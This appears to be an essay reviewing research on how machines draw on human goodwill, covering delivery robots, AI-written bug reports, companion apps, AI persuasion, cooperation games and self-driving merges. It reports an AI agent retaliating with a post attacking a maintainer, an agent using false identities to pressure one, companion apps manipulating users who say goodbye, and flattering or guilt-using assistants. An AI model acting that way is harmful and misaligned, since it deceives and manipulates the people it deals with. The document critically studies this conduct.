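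Some invented figures show why both sides have a point. Suppose that each of a company's 1,000 robots needs one half-minute push a day. Passers-by then give about 8 hours a day between them, and nobody notices the loss. If employees had to make a 20-minute trip for each push, the work would take about 340 hours a day, or more than 40 full working days. The company therefore saves a great deal while each passer-by gives very little. But if it dismisses its rescue staff because strangers do the job for free, it is relying on their gifts to run its business, and has no good reason to keep the whole saving.

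Passers-by may also misjudge whether a robot needs their help. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours following delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. Human operators accompanied the robots, dressed to blend into the crowd and carrying controllers to deal with problems. They were supposed to stay out of customers' sight, and came forward only when someone struggled to collect an order. If a paid operator is nearby, a stuck robot doesn't need a passer-by to free it.

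Refusing to help a robot is harder for some people than for others. A pedestrian can usually walk past a stuck robot, but a wheelchair user may be unable to get round one that blocks the pavement. Cheon and Shin also interviewed shop staff, who had to carry orders outside and load them into the robots, which human riders had done themselves. If a worker didn't open the lid in time, the app kept beeping and then someone called. The shops had agreed to take part, but an employee working alone could hardly refuse.

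### When asking costs almost nothing

CoBot has to travel to the people it asks for help, one at a time, while a language model can send requests to thousands of people for very little money. Volunteers who maintain free software were among the first affected, because anyone can send them a bug report or a proposed change to the code.

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In a July 2025 blog post, he estimated that about a fifth of that year's security reports to the project were machine-written junk and that only about 5 per cent described a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for at least half an hour each. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 person-hours for every genuine vulnerability reported. About three quarters of the reports were mistaken but not obviously machine-written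 junk, so AI was not the whole problem.

The team could not ignore the reports, since any of them might have described a real vulnerability in software that much of the internet uses. Maintainers have to read a report before they can safely reject it, and reading it is most of the work. If a project pays $500 for a genuine vulnerability, a report with a 1 per cent chance of being right is worth an average of $5 to its sender. That would not justify a day spent writing the report by hand, but it is profitable if a model can write it in a minute. A hundred such reports would take a team like curl's at least 150 hours to handle.

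Curl began asking people whether they had used AI and banning those who sent junk. At the end of January 2026 it also stopped paying for reports, which removed the $5 in this example but also the reward for careful researchers. AI tools can help maintainers too. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of problems he had found with such tools, which led to around 50 fixes. A report is useful if its sender has checked it, even if an AI found the bug. If the sender hasn't, volunteers have to check a problem that probably doesn't exist.

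Refusing a request can also provoke retaliation. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, described rejecting an AI agent's code under a policy that required a human to be responsible for each contribution. The agent then published a post attacking him by name. Other requests are unacceptable simply because the agent lies about who it is. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, by Stokel-Walker, describes an August 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute about an agent that used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused.

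### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so their makers gain when users stay longer. Some users say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations in three sets of records, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

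Researchers had GPT-4o play a human user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They then classified the app's replies, 200 from each app. The share of replies that tried to keep the user by emotional means was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation. None of its replies did so, and including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

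Flourish shows that a companion app can let people go, but the audit doesn't reveal why the others often don't. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, apps where users create many of the characters. A clingy reply could come from the company's instructions, the character's author or training that rewarded long conversations.

The replies in the audit also included a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye (3 per cent), and some replies used more than one tactic. De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect of the other five tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The experimenters asked them to say goodbye, and Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of the five tactics. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of the replies and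 rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness, as if leaving would hurt the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
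| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretended physical restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The hint raised the number of further messages about sixteenfold, though from a very low starting point, and people stayed less than a minute and a half longer. People who received the hint stayed out of curiosity. After the other replies, the extra messages often came from people answering back in anger. Enjoyment explained none of the increase, and neither did guilt, even when Jessie said that it existed solely for the user, though 15 minutes may be too short for anyone to feel responsible for a companion.

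Many participants stayed to be polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after the user said goodbye. The user replied courteously in 43 per cent of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75 per cent. Some users reassured the program before they left. They showed the program the consideration they would show a person, and its replies delayed them by appealing to that consideration.

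Users may quit an app for good if its companion acts needy, but the table suggests that they would not quit over the hint. The hint held people longest, yet it raised their intention to quit no more than a neutral goodbye did. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would have no reason to drop it. But participants were stating their intentions about an imaginary app, and none had a long relationship with the companion. A lonely user who talks to the same character every evening might be much slower to leave, or might come to see the pleading as routine and ignore it.

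The needy reply fails the first question of the test. Nothing suggests that the program suffers when a user logs off, whereas the company may lose advertising time. Users know that they are talking to software, but the reply misrepresents whose interest is at stake. Refusing takes only one tap to close the app, but the reply is written to make that feel unkind. The hint is less clear-cut. It is fair if the companion has something useful to tell the user, but it exploits the user's curiosity if the companion has nothing to tell and is only prolonging the conversation.

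### Appeals to duty and to self-interest

An appeal to feeling can also benefit the person who hears it. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), an AI assistant tried to persuade people to give more, or less, to a common pool. The 1,283 participants played five rounds in groups of about five. In each round, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to give to prevent an imaginary flood. If the group gave an average of at least 6 tokens each, everyone kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise, there was an 80 per cent chance that everyone lost them.

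In some groups, players just chose an amount to give. In others, they made a provisional pledge, read a fixed message or chatted with the assistant, and then chose a final amount. All members of a group got the same treatment. One version of the assistant adapted its arguments to whether a questionnaire had classed the player as cooperative or individualistic. For cooperative players who pledged too little, its instructions called for "subtle guilt" about letting the team down. With individualistic players, it presented giving as insurance for their own earnings.

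| Treatment | Average contribution | Rounds in which the group met its target (of 5) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message for giving | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Assistant for giving | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Assistant for giving, adapted to the player | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Assistant for keeping | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Assistant for keeping, adapted to the player | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

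The assistant that argued for giving helped mainly in the first round, while the one that argued for keeping had a larger effect that remained significant throughout the game. Møller and colleagues warn that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation.

The difference in size is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Untreated groups met the target in 3.75 of 5 rounds, so the assistant that encouraged giving could add at most 1.25 successes. It added up to 0.54, or 43 per cent of what was possible. The assistant that encouraged keeping removed up to 1.71 of the 3.75 successes, or 46 per cent. It also suggested larger changes, typically telling players to cut their pledge by 2 or 3 tokens, while the other suggested an increase of about 1. The difference in how long the effects lasted is harder to explain this way. One possible reason is that conditional cooperators give less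 after seeing their group fail, so early failures can lead to more failures.

The selfish advice was also bad for the people who took it. If the other four players give 6 tokens each, a player who also gives 6 keeps 4. A player who gives 5 makes the group miss its target and has only a 20 per cent chance of keeping the other 5 tokens, for an average of 1. Across the whole game, groups with the adapted version of this assistant earned 28 per cent less than untreated groups. The arguments sounded as if they served the listener, so it matters to get an honest answer about who benefits even when nobody asks for a favour.

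The assistant that encouraged giving is easier to defend, because the flood was a real danger within the game and players gained from avoiding it. But it had instructions to influence people subtly, and if players took it for a neutral adviser, it was not honest about its purpose. Using guilt was also questionable, since a plain calculation would have supported giving too.

### Raising money for a good cause

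Donating to charity is a purer case of goodwill, because the donor gets nothing back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from Appco, a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each of 2,888 participants had a text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control group chatted about something unrelated to the charity or politics.

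People who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's effect was a little over three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between the two is more certain, with a margin of error of about 3.4 pence either way. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

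The comparison favoured the AI in one respect, since canvassers usually work face to face and here they had to type. In the same researchers' earlier experiments on political opinions, the AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while champion debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Charities therefore can't assume that a chatbot would also outperform a good canvasser on a doorstep.

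The stakes were also small, since a participant could lose at most a pound that they had only just earned. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

The donation appeal meets part of the test, because the need is real and the money goes to children, not to the asker. But donors have to rely on what the asker tells them about that need. In the opinion experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. The AI in the donation study had instructions to give concrete facts about what a gift achieves. If those facts are wrong, the appeal takes money under false pretences, even for a good charity. Since donors can't check the claims themselves, the fundraiser must check them.

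Honesty about identity means telling donors that they are talking to a program and who runs it, including any firm that takes a share of the money. Donors can refuse easily if the program accepts their first no. Participants gave the AI much higher ratings than the canvassers for how much it led them from small commitments to larger ones, a method that works by making it awkward to stop. Such ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been persuaded, so they don't prove that the AI used the method more. A fundraiser who wants to avoid exploiting donors' goodwill could still rule out the method.

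Even an appeal that meets every criterion can become a burden when repeating it costs almost nothing. At the experiment's rate of £140 an hour, a canvasser's ten-minute conversation costs about £23, so a charity has to choose whom to approach. A program could approach everyone every week, and every charity could use one. Each charity would gain by asking more often, but together they would wear out the donors they all depend on, as unchecked bug reports wear out volunteers. CoBot's planner avoids this by tracking whom it has asked and how recently. Charities would need to share such a record, because requests from any of them wear on the same donor's patience.

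## How machines change cooperation within groups

Machines that draw on people's goodwill can change how people treat each other. For example, people worn out by automated appeals may also turn away a human canvasser. Machines that help people, by contributing to a shared project or making room in traffic, can also have an effect. People might follow their example, or might have less reason to make an effort themselves.

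### Leaving the cost to the machines

People have most reason to leave contributing to machines when a group must reach a target to avoid a disaster. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models such groups. Each member has an endowment b and can contribute a fraction c of it. If at least M members contribute, the group is safe. Otherwise, with probability r, everyone loses everything. One member's contribution determines whether the group reaches the target only when exactly M − 1 others contribute, and then it leaves that member better off on average if r is greater than c. If more or fewer others contribute, it is wasted.

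Suppose six people have 10 tokens each and can contribute 4. If fewer than three contribute, they face a 90 per cent risk of losing everything. Someone who expects exactly two others to contribute keeps 6 tokens by joining them and an average of 1 by refusing. If machines that always contribute replace three of the six people, the group has enough contributions whatever the others do. Each remaining person then keeps 10 tokens by refusing and 6 by contributing, so people who care only about their own tokens stop contributing. Their refusal harms nobody unless the machines' tokens belong to someone.

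Less reliable machines do more damage. If all three machines contribute 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise none of them does, a person who refuses to contribute keeps 6.4 tokens on average. That is still more than the 6 they would keep if the three people met the target by themselves, so the people refuse and the group misses its target four times in ten. A group of six people, three of whom always contributed, would never miss it and would keep 8 tokens each on average. The people keep more by contributing only when the machines contribute less than about 56 per cent of the time.

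Terrucha and colleagues found much the same in computer simulations with no human participants, in which members of a population imitate whoever earns more. When the risk was high, members contributed far less alongside cooperative machines and more alongside uncooperative ones. When the risk was low, machines made success more likely without reducing members' contributions.

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier experiment with human participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. They put participants in groups of six and gave each person 40 units, of which they could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If a group contributed at least 120 units in total, everyone in it kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90 per cent chance that everyone lost it.

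| Who made the contributions | Groups | Met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 69% |
| Six programs, each chosen by a participant from five | 15 | 87% |
| Six programs, each adjusted by a participant | 8 | 88% |

The programs in the mixed groups came from groups that had met the target, but the mixed groups did no better than people alone. Terrucha and colleagues note that people in the mixed groups kept more money on average, so they may have left part of the cost to the programs. Other results fit that explanation less well. In the mixed groups that succeeded, people contributed more in the early rounds. Participants also wrongly believed that the programs gave less than people did, so they were not knowingly leaving the cost to the programs. The evidence that people free-ride on machines when a group faces a shared risk therefore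 comes mainly from the model.

### Choosing a delegate in advance

In the last two rows of the table, participants made their decisions before the game, and programs then played all ten rounds for them. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that a program works as a commitment device, removing the temptation to stop giving halfway through and the urge to retaliate after a round in which others gave little.

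The participants' choices fit this explanation. When they could adjust the program themselves, 31 per cent had it give 2 units in every round, one member's share of the target. Another 41 per cent chose a program that stepped in when the others gave too little. Only 8 per cent chose one that never gave.

Delegates met the target in 20 of 23 groups and people in 8 of 12, but with so few groups the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it may come from deciding early and have little to do with machines. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by de Melo and colleagues in which people acted more fairly through a program than in person, but were just as fair when they stated beforehand what they would do in each situation.

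Delegation can also make people less generous. In other experiments that Fernández Domingos and colleagues review, people with money to share picked human delegates who gave little away, and people who designed programs to negotiate for them made the programs more selfish. A group with a target gains if everyone sticks to a plan, but when two sides divide money, each gains at the other's expense, and a delegate can take the blame for a mean offer.

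### Machines that give, obey or copy

Many shared projects have no target, and every contribution does some good. The public goods game represents these, and Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, used it to compare three policies for machines. A player has k others in the group, of whom N contribute. Each contribution costs 1 token, the game multiplies the total by r, and all k + 1 members share the result equally:

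Payoff for contributing = r(N + 1)/(k + 1) − 1

Payoff for keeping the token = rN/(k + 1)

Contributing changes a player's payoff by r/(k + 1) − 1. In a group of five, a player therefore gains by contributing only if r is at least 5. N cancels out because other members' contributions benefit a player equally whether or not the player contributes.

The first policy, which required machines always to contribute, did not change the players' behaviour because a selfish player still did better by keeping the token. The machines raised everyone's payoff, but total contributions increased only by what the machines gave.

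Under the second policy, each player decided how often the machines in their group contributed. Each machine's contribution earned the player r/5 tokens at no cost. Players came to keep their own tokens and have the machines contribute. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who programs another car to let them join from a slip road and loses no time while it waits.

Under the third policy, the machines copied the player. If one of the four others is a machine, the player's token brings a second one with it. The two together return 2r/5 to the player, which covers the cost once r reaches 2.5. If machines make up a share ρ of the others, contributing pays when

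r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

| Machines among the other four | Multiplier needed if machines always give or obey the player | Multiplier needed if machines copy the player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |

These results come from algebra and computer simulation. The players were 1,024 simulated individuals, each with a probability of contributing. Over 10,000 generations, those who earned more left more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes. Michigan State University's announcement of the study's journal publication, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), has a subtitle claiming that AI agents "override natural human greed", although the study had no human participants.

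Two of the model's assumptions are especially important. First, the simulated players respond only to payoffs, so the model does not capture how machines that always contribute might encourage conditional cooperators to contribute too. Second, copying is easy in the simulation because the machines copy only the one player whose payoff is counted, and they do so without error.

In a real group, a machine would have several people to copy. If it matched their average contribution, each person would have little influence on it, and contributing would pay only if the multiplier r were at least the number of people in the group. With four people and one machine, r would have to be at least 4 instead of 2.5. Copying would still help, but much less than the table suggests. The machine's owner would also have to pay for its contributions, which cost the simulated players nothing.

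Other models make different assumptions and get different results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews some in which a few machines that always cooperate are enough to stabilise cooperation, though this can depend on how strongly people favour strategies that earn more. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) placed programmed agents at random in a simulated social network and found that an intermediate number promoted cooperation best. Because the models conflict on whether machines that always cooperate can change people's behaviour, the question needs experiments.

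### Bots that help people choose their neighbours

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes experiments in which groups of 16 people played 30 rounds of a game in a network, each linked to about four others. In each round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. Players could occasionally make or break a link. In most groups, the researchers also linked each player to a simple bot.

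Without bots, the share of people who cooperated fell from 65 per cent in the first round to 36 per cent in the last. Bots that always cooperated did not materially change this decline, and neither did bots that copied their neighbour's last move. Other bots always cooperated too, but also offered people extra chances to change their links:

| What the bots offered | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
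|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| A link to a cooperator | 70% | 32% |
| A random change of link | 67% | 68% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60% | 79% |

Dropping defectors works because it can push their earnings below those of cooperators. A defector with five cooperative neighbours earns 50 cents a round, while a cooperator in the same position earns 25. If three of the five neighbours drop the defector, the defector earns 20 cents. Offering everyone a link to a cooperator had the opposite effect, because it also gave defectors new people to exploit.

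The groups that could drop defectors happened to start with the lowest rate of cooperation, so part of their rise may be a return to normal. Even so, their final rate was well above the starting rate in any other condition. The rate includes people whose neighbours had dropped them, so some defectors must have changed their behaviour. Each condition had only eight groups, but the difference between this kind of bot and each of the others was too large to be explained by chance.

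A single bot with five links could also raise cooperation in a group of 16 people. It cut its links to defectors and formed links with cooperators, then suggested that its new neighbours cut their own links to defectors. Once they had no such links left, it introduced them to more cooperators. These introductions had failed as a policy for everyone, but they worked when the bot made them only for people who were already cooperating.

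Dropping defectors also worked when players knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them. The bots suggested that people reconsider their links to other people, so the method did not require goodwill towards the bots. But it is a form of ostracism, and a bot with wrong information could lead players to cut off someone who did not deserve it. Shirado and Christakis also warn that groups made tightly knit in this way may become more prone to groupthink.

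Bots can also help where nobody is tempted to be selfish. In Shirado and Christakis (2017), *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, people in networks of 20 each chose one of three colours, and everyone earned more the sooner no two neighbours had the same colour. Groups often got stuck when each person had made the best choice given their neighbours' colours, but some neighbours still matched.

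The researchers replaced three people with bots that usually chose the colour with the fewest clashes but picked at random 10 per cent of the time. When these bots held the best-connected positions, the median time to a solution fell from 232 seconds to 103. Their occasional random choices helped the group get out of dead ends, and even people with no link to a bot got stuck less. People were less satisfied with their neighbours the more randomly the bots behaved.

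The other eight combinations of randomness and position made no significant difference. With nine comparisons, chance alone would produce a result as strong as the successful one about 13 per cent of the time. But a further experiment with 340 people who knew about the bots gave similar solution times, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### When one member of the group is an AI

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested whether the machine penalty also appears when the machine is one member of a group. Three people and a program played ten rounds of a public goods game, and each player had 100 tokens per round. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.5 and divided the result among the four. Some groups were told that the fourth member was an AI, and others that it was a person. After each round, participants saw only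 the group's total.

The label made almost no difference. Among the 236 participants, average contributions with the two labels differed by 0.4 tokens, with a margin of error of about 3.4 tokens. How much a person and the rest of the group had given in the previous round did predict that person's contribution. The analysis treated participants as independent, although members of a group were reacting to the same totals, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider. Nearly a fifth of participants doubted what they had been told about the group, but excluding them did not reveal an effect.

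The program's behaviour also made no significant difference to what people gave, whether it gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average. Payoffs help explain why matching did not raise contributions. Each token returned 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it, and the matching program then gave about a third of a token more over the following rounds, which returned another 0.125. A selfish player would therefore still lose half a token for every token given. A program that gave everything was hard to recognise as an example to follow, because people saw its contribution only as part of a total.

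These results can be compatible with the machine penalty in pairs. A second mover in a trust game knows that the AI has cooperated and decides alone how much to return to it. In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, nobody could see what the AI had given or make the AI alone lose out. Two thirds of the 1.125 tokens that each contribution brought to the other members went to people, so anyone who wanted to exploit the AI would have hurt two people as well. Mutzner and colleagues also cite work by Makovi and colleagues in which the penalty appeared in groups when participants believed that all their partners were machines. Peer punishment alone did not remove the penalty, but combining rewards and punishment did.

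People may also cooperate less when they suspect others in their group of using AI. In Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, participants each had 20 tokens for a single round of a public goods game and were not allowed to use AI themselves. Those who knew that nobody else in their group could use it contributed 9.5 tokens on average. Those who knew that some of the others might use it contributed 7.4, or 22 per cent less.

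The two sets of participants had similar expectations of how much others would give (7.8 and 7.3 tokens), so distrust explains little of the fall. Possible AI use seems to have had a larger effect on the norm for giving, since the amount participants thought others would consider appropriate dropped from 8.6 tokens to 6.6. Participants also felt less close to group members who might be using AI. The result needs repeating, however, because the researchers used a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance.

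Participants could not have known what advice an AI would give. When the researchers asked two models 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving everything 54 times and nothing 43 times. Suspicion of AI-assisted partners could therefore be justified or mistaken, depending on which model those partners used.

These groups may have differed from Mutzner and colleagues' because the AI had a different role. A program that plays as one of four members does not change the other people's motives, whereas an AI adviser could change how any of them behaves. The number of rounds may matter too, because people who play only once cannot correct a wrong idea of what the group considers normal.

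### From machines back to people

A machine can also affect cooperation by doing something that two people would otherwise have to settle themselves. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023). Pairs of participants remotely drove robotic vehicles in a repeated task that required one of them to give way. The researchers varied whether the vehicles had automatic braking or steering, and whether the drivers could communicate.

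Shirado and colleagues found that automatic braking made people more willing to give way, while automatic steering prevented them from developing the habit of taking turns. Turn-taking did not recover after the researchers switched the steering assistance off. A likely reason is that a vehicle that swerves by itself avoids the crash without either driver giving way, so neither has a favour to return. An evaluation based only on how smoothly the vehicles passed each other would have missed the loss of turn-taking. The experiment involved two strangers and a short series of encounters. Drivers on real roads already have habits of giving way and may be slower to lose them.

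Mutzner and colleagues found some evidence that a habit of exploiting machines may not spread to how people treat each other. After the group game, each participant played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone they believed to be another member of their group. People from groups with a supposed AI cooperated about as often as people from groups labelled all-human. Participants were more likely to cooperate if they or their groups had given more in the group game, which suggests that their experience in the group influenced their later choices but the AI label didn't.

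But nobody in those groups could exploit the AI separately, so they had no chance to form the habit. To test whether it carries over to people, researchers would have to let some participants profit repeatedly from betraying a machine, give others no such opportunity, and then have both play with strangers. They would have to be strangers because someone who has just learned that a group is generous may cooperate because they expect it to be generous again.

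The evidence about flattery is more direct. In experiments published in 2025, Cheng and colleagues had people consult an AI about conflicts with others. When the AI flattered them by taking their side, they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers measured what people said they were willing to do, so some may have made up with the other person anyway.

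Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the same AI again. Training an assistant on users' approval would therefore reward advice that makes conflicts harder to mend. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who has no way to rate the assistant.

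## When relying on goodwill is a sound design choice

Relying on people gives a better average payoff than the safe option when they cooperate more often than the break-even rate, (S − W)/(C − W), where C is the system's payoff if they cooperate, W is its payoff if they don't, and S is its payoff from the safe option. A sound design has to work even if the forecast of cooperation is somewhat wrong, so it also needs a cautious estimate of the cooperation rate, a limit on the worst loss, and an allowance for change.

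### A stricter break-even rule

A self-driving car can merge at once, relying on a driver in the next lane to make room, or wait for a clear gap. In this example with invented numbers, merging at once saves 10 seconds over waiting if the driver makes room. If the driver doesn't, the cars collide, which the designer counts as a loss of 100,000 seconds. Merging at once is therefore better than waiting only if drivers make room more than 100,000/100,010 of the time, or about 99.99 per cent.

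Suppose the car's makers have recorded 10,000 such merges, and the driver made room every time. The average rate of cooperation is 100 per cent, well above break-even. But if one driver in 10,000 fails to make room, there is still a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 merges. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proves a general version of this. If a failure has a probability p below 0.1, a test of 1/p trials has at least a 13.5 per cent chance of missing it. The paper concludes that nobody can realistically prove a self-driving car safe by counting miles, especially since any change to the planning software would restart the count.

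A cautious estimate uses the lowest rate that the data don't rule out at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 1 − 3/n after n encounters without a failure. For 10,000 merges it is 99.97 per cent, and at that rate merging loses about 20 seconds on average. The makers would need about 30,000 merges without a failure for the estimate to reach break-even.

Caution matters more when a planner chooses among many options. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026) warns that a planner will exploit errors in its model wherever the model fails to flag them. Suppose drivers make room 90 per cent of the time at each of ten junctions, and the car has estimated each rate from 100 encounters. If it picks the junction with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be more than 4 percentage points too high, even though the ten estimates are unbiased.

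Limiting the worst loss helps more than collecting data. If the car edges towards the lane slowly enough to stop before it enters, a driver who doesn't make room might delay it by 40 seconds. The break-even rate falls to 40/50, or 80 per cent, and 14 encounters without a failure are enough to support it. Limiting the loss also protects against a badly chosen value for it. The 100,000 seconds in the example are about 28 hours, which might be a reasonable value for a damaged car but not for a death. If the loss were a billion seconds, roughly 30 years of life, the makers would need about 300 million merges without a failure. No test fleet could supply that evidence, so the car should not make a merge that is safe only if the other driver is generous.

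The last safeguard allows for people learning the machine's habits. If the cautious estimate is q, cooperation falls by d percentage points a month, and the makers check it every t months, they should rely on it only if

q − dt > (S − W)/(C − W)

For the slower merge, if a cautious estimate starts at 90 per cent and falls by 2 points a month, it reaches break-even after five months, so the makers need to check before then. They can't know d before launch, and a short trial may miss the decline.

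### What a car may assume about other drivers

Engineers can also write down what a car may expect of others, instead of leaving it to a forecast. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did this at the driving-technology company Mobileye with a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It puts numbers on the legal duty of care, under which everyone must take reasonable care not to harm others. For a car that follows another, the minimum safe distance is

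d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

The rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it might accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking to be expected from the front car. The first three terms give the rear car's stopping distance, and the last gives the front car's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

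Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ at half a second, a at 2 metres per second squared, b at 4 and B at 8. The safe distance is then about 40 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops in 5 metres less than the safe distance allows for, and the guarantee fails. A rear car that accelerated as much as the rules allow and then braked at 4 would hit it. If the rear car instead held its speed during the response time, it would stop with less than half a metre to spare.

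A higher value for B would cover more drivers but lengthen the gap. With no limit on B, the last term disappears and the safe distance grows to 65 metres, as if the front car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and argue that regulators should set the values. The choice is partly political because it determines how much risk people accept in return for shorter gaps.

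RSS allows a merging car to affect how others drive, because a car that had to leave everyone else's motion undisturbed would block traffic. At a junction, a car without priority may pull in if the car with priority can still stop in time. The merging car relies on the other driver to brake moderately after a normal response time, which the duty of care already requires, and not on the driver's kindness. The Google car that pulled out in front of a bus in 2016 had relied on the bus driver to yield.

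If another driver breaks the assumptions, that driver is responsible for any resulting crash. The RSS car must still try to avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another. The model is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, but it cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one. Passengers may be hurt whoever is to blame, so a designer who follows RSS still has to consider how bad W could be and how often drivers break the rules.

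*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the model with formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. Such proofs show that cars which follow the rules don't collide as long as the assumptions hold. Observation is needed to find out whether drivers behave as assumed.

The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists a minimum set of reasonably foreseeable assumptions about how other road users move, which an automated car's safety model must take into account. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard includes no procedure for checking whether a car conforms, doesn't prescribe the car's own behaviour, and doesn't guarantee that conforming cars are safe with each other. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard also leaves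 it to regulators or manufacturers to refine the assumptions, for instance to suit the places where a car will operate.

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used the standard's method to find values for such assumptions. They chose driving scenarios, identified which aspects of motion mattered for safety, and took numerical limits from recorded traffic. These limits are better than guesses, but they may stop being accurate once drivers recognise automated cars and treat them differently.

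The assumptions in IEEE 2846 are also limited to what other road users may reasonably do. As *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out, they don't cover what those road users may reasonably expect from the automated car. The paper proposes a framework that would monitor how predictable the car is to them. A car that needs others to make room should meet some predictability requirement of this kind, because drivers can't cooperate with a manoeuvre they don't anticipate.

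### Noticing when a person doesn't fit the forecast

Fixed assumptions treat a considerate driver and a distracted one alike. With confidence-aware prediction, a system tracks how well its model fits the person in front of it and becomes more cautious when the fit is poor. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built the method on the noisily rational model of human choice, but reinterpreted β, the reliability of the person's choices, as the robot's confidence in its own model. After each observed action u in situation x, the robot updates its belief b about β:

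new b(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) × b(β)

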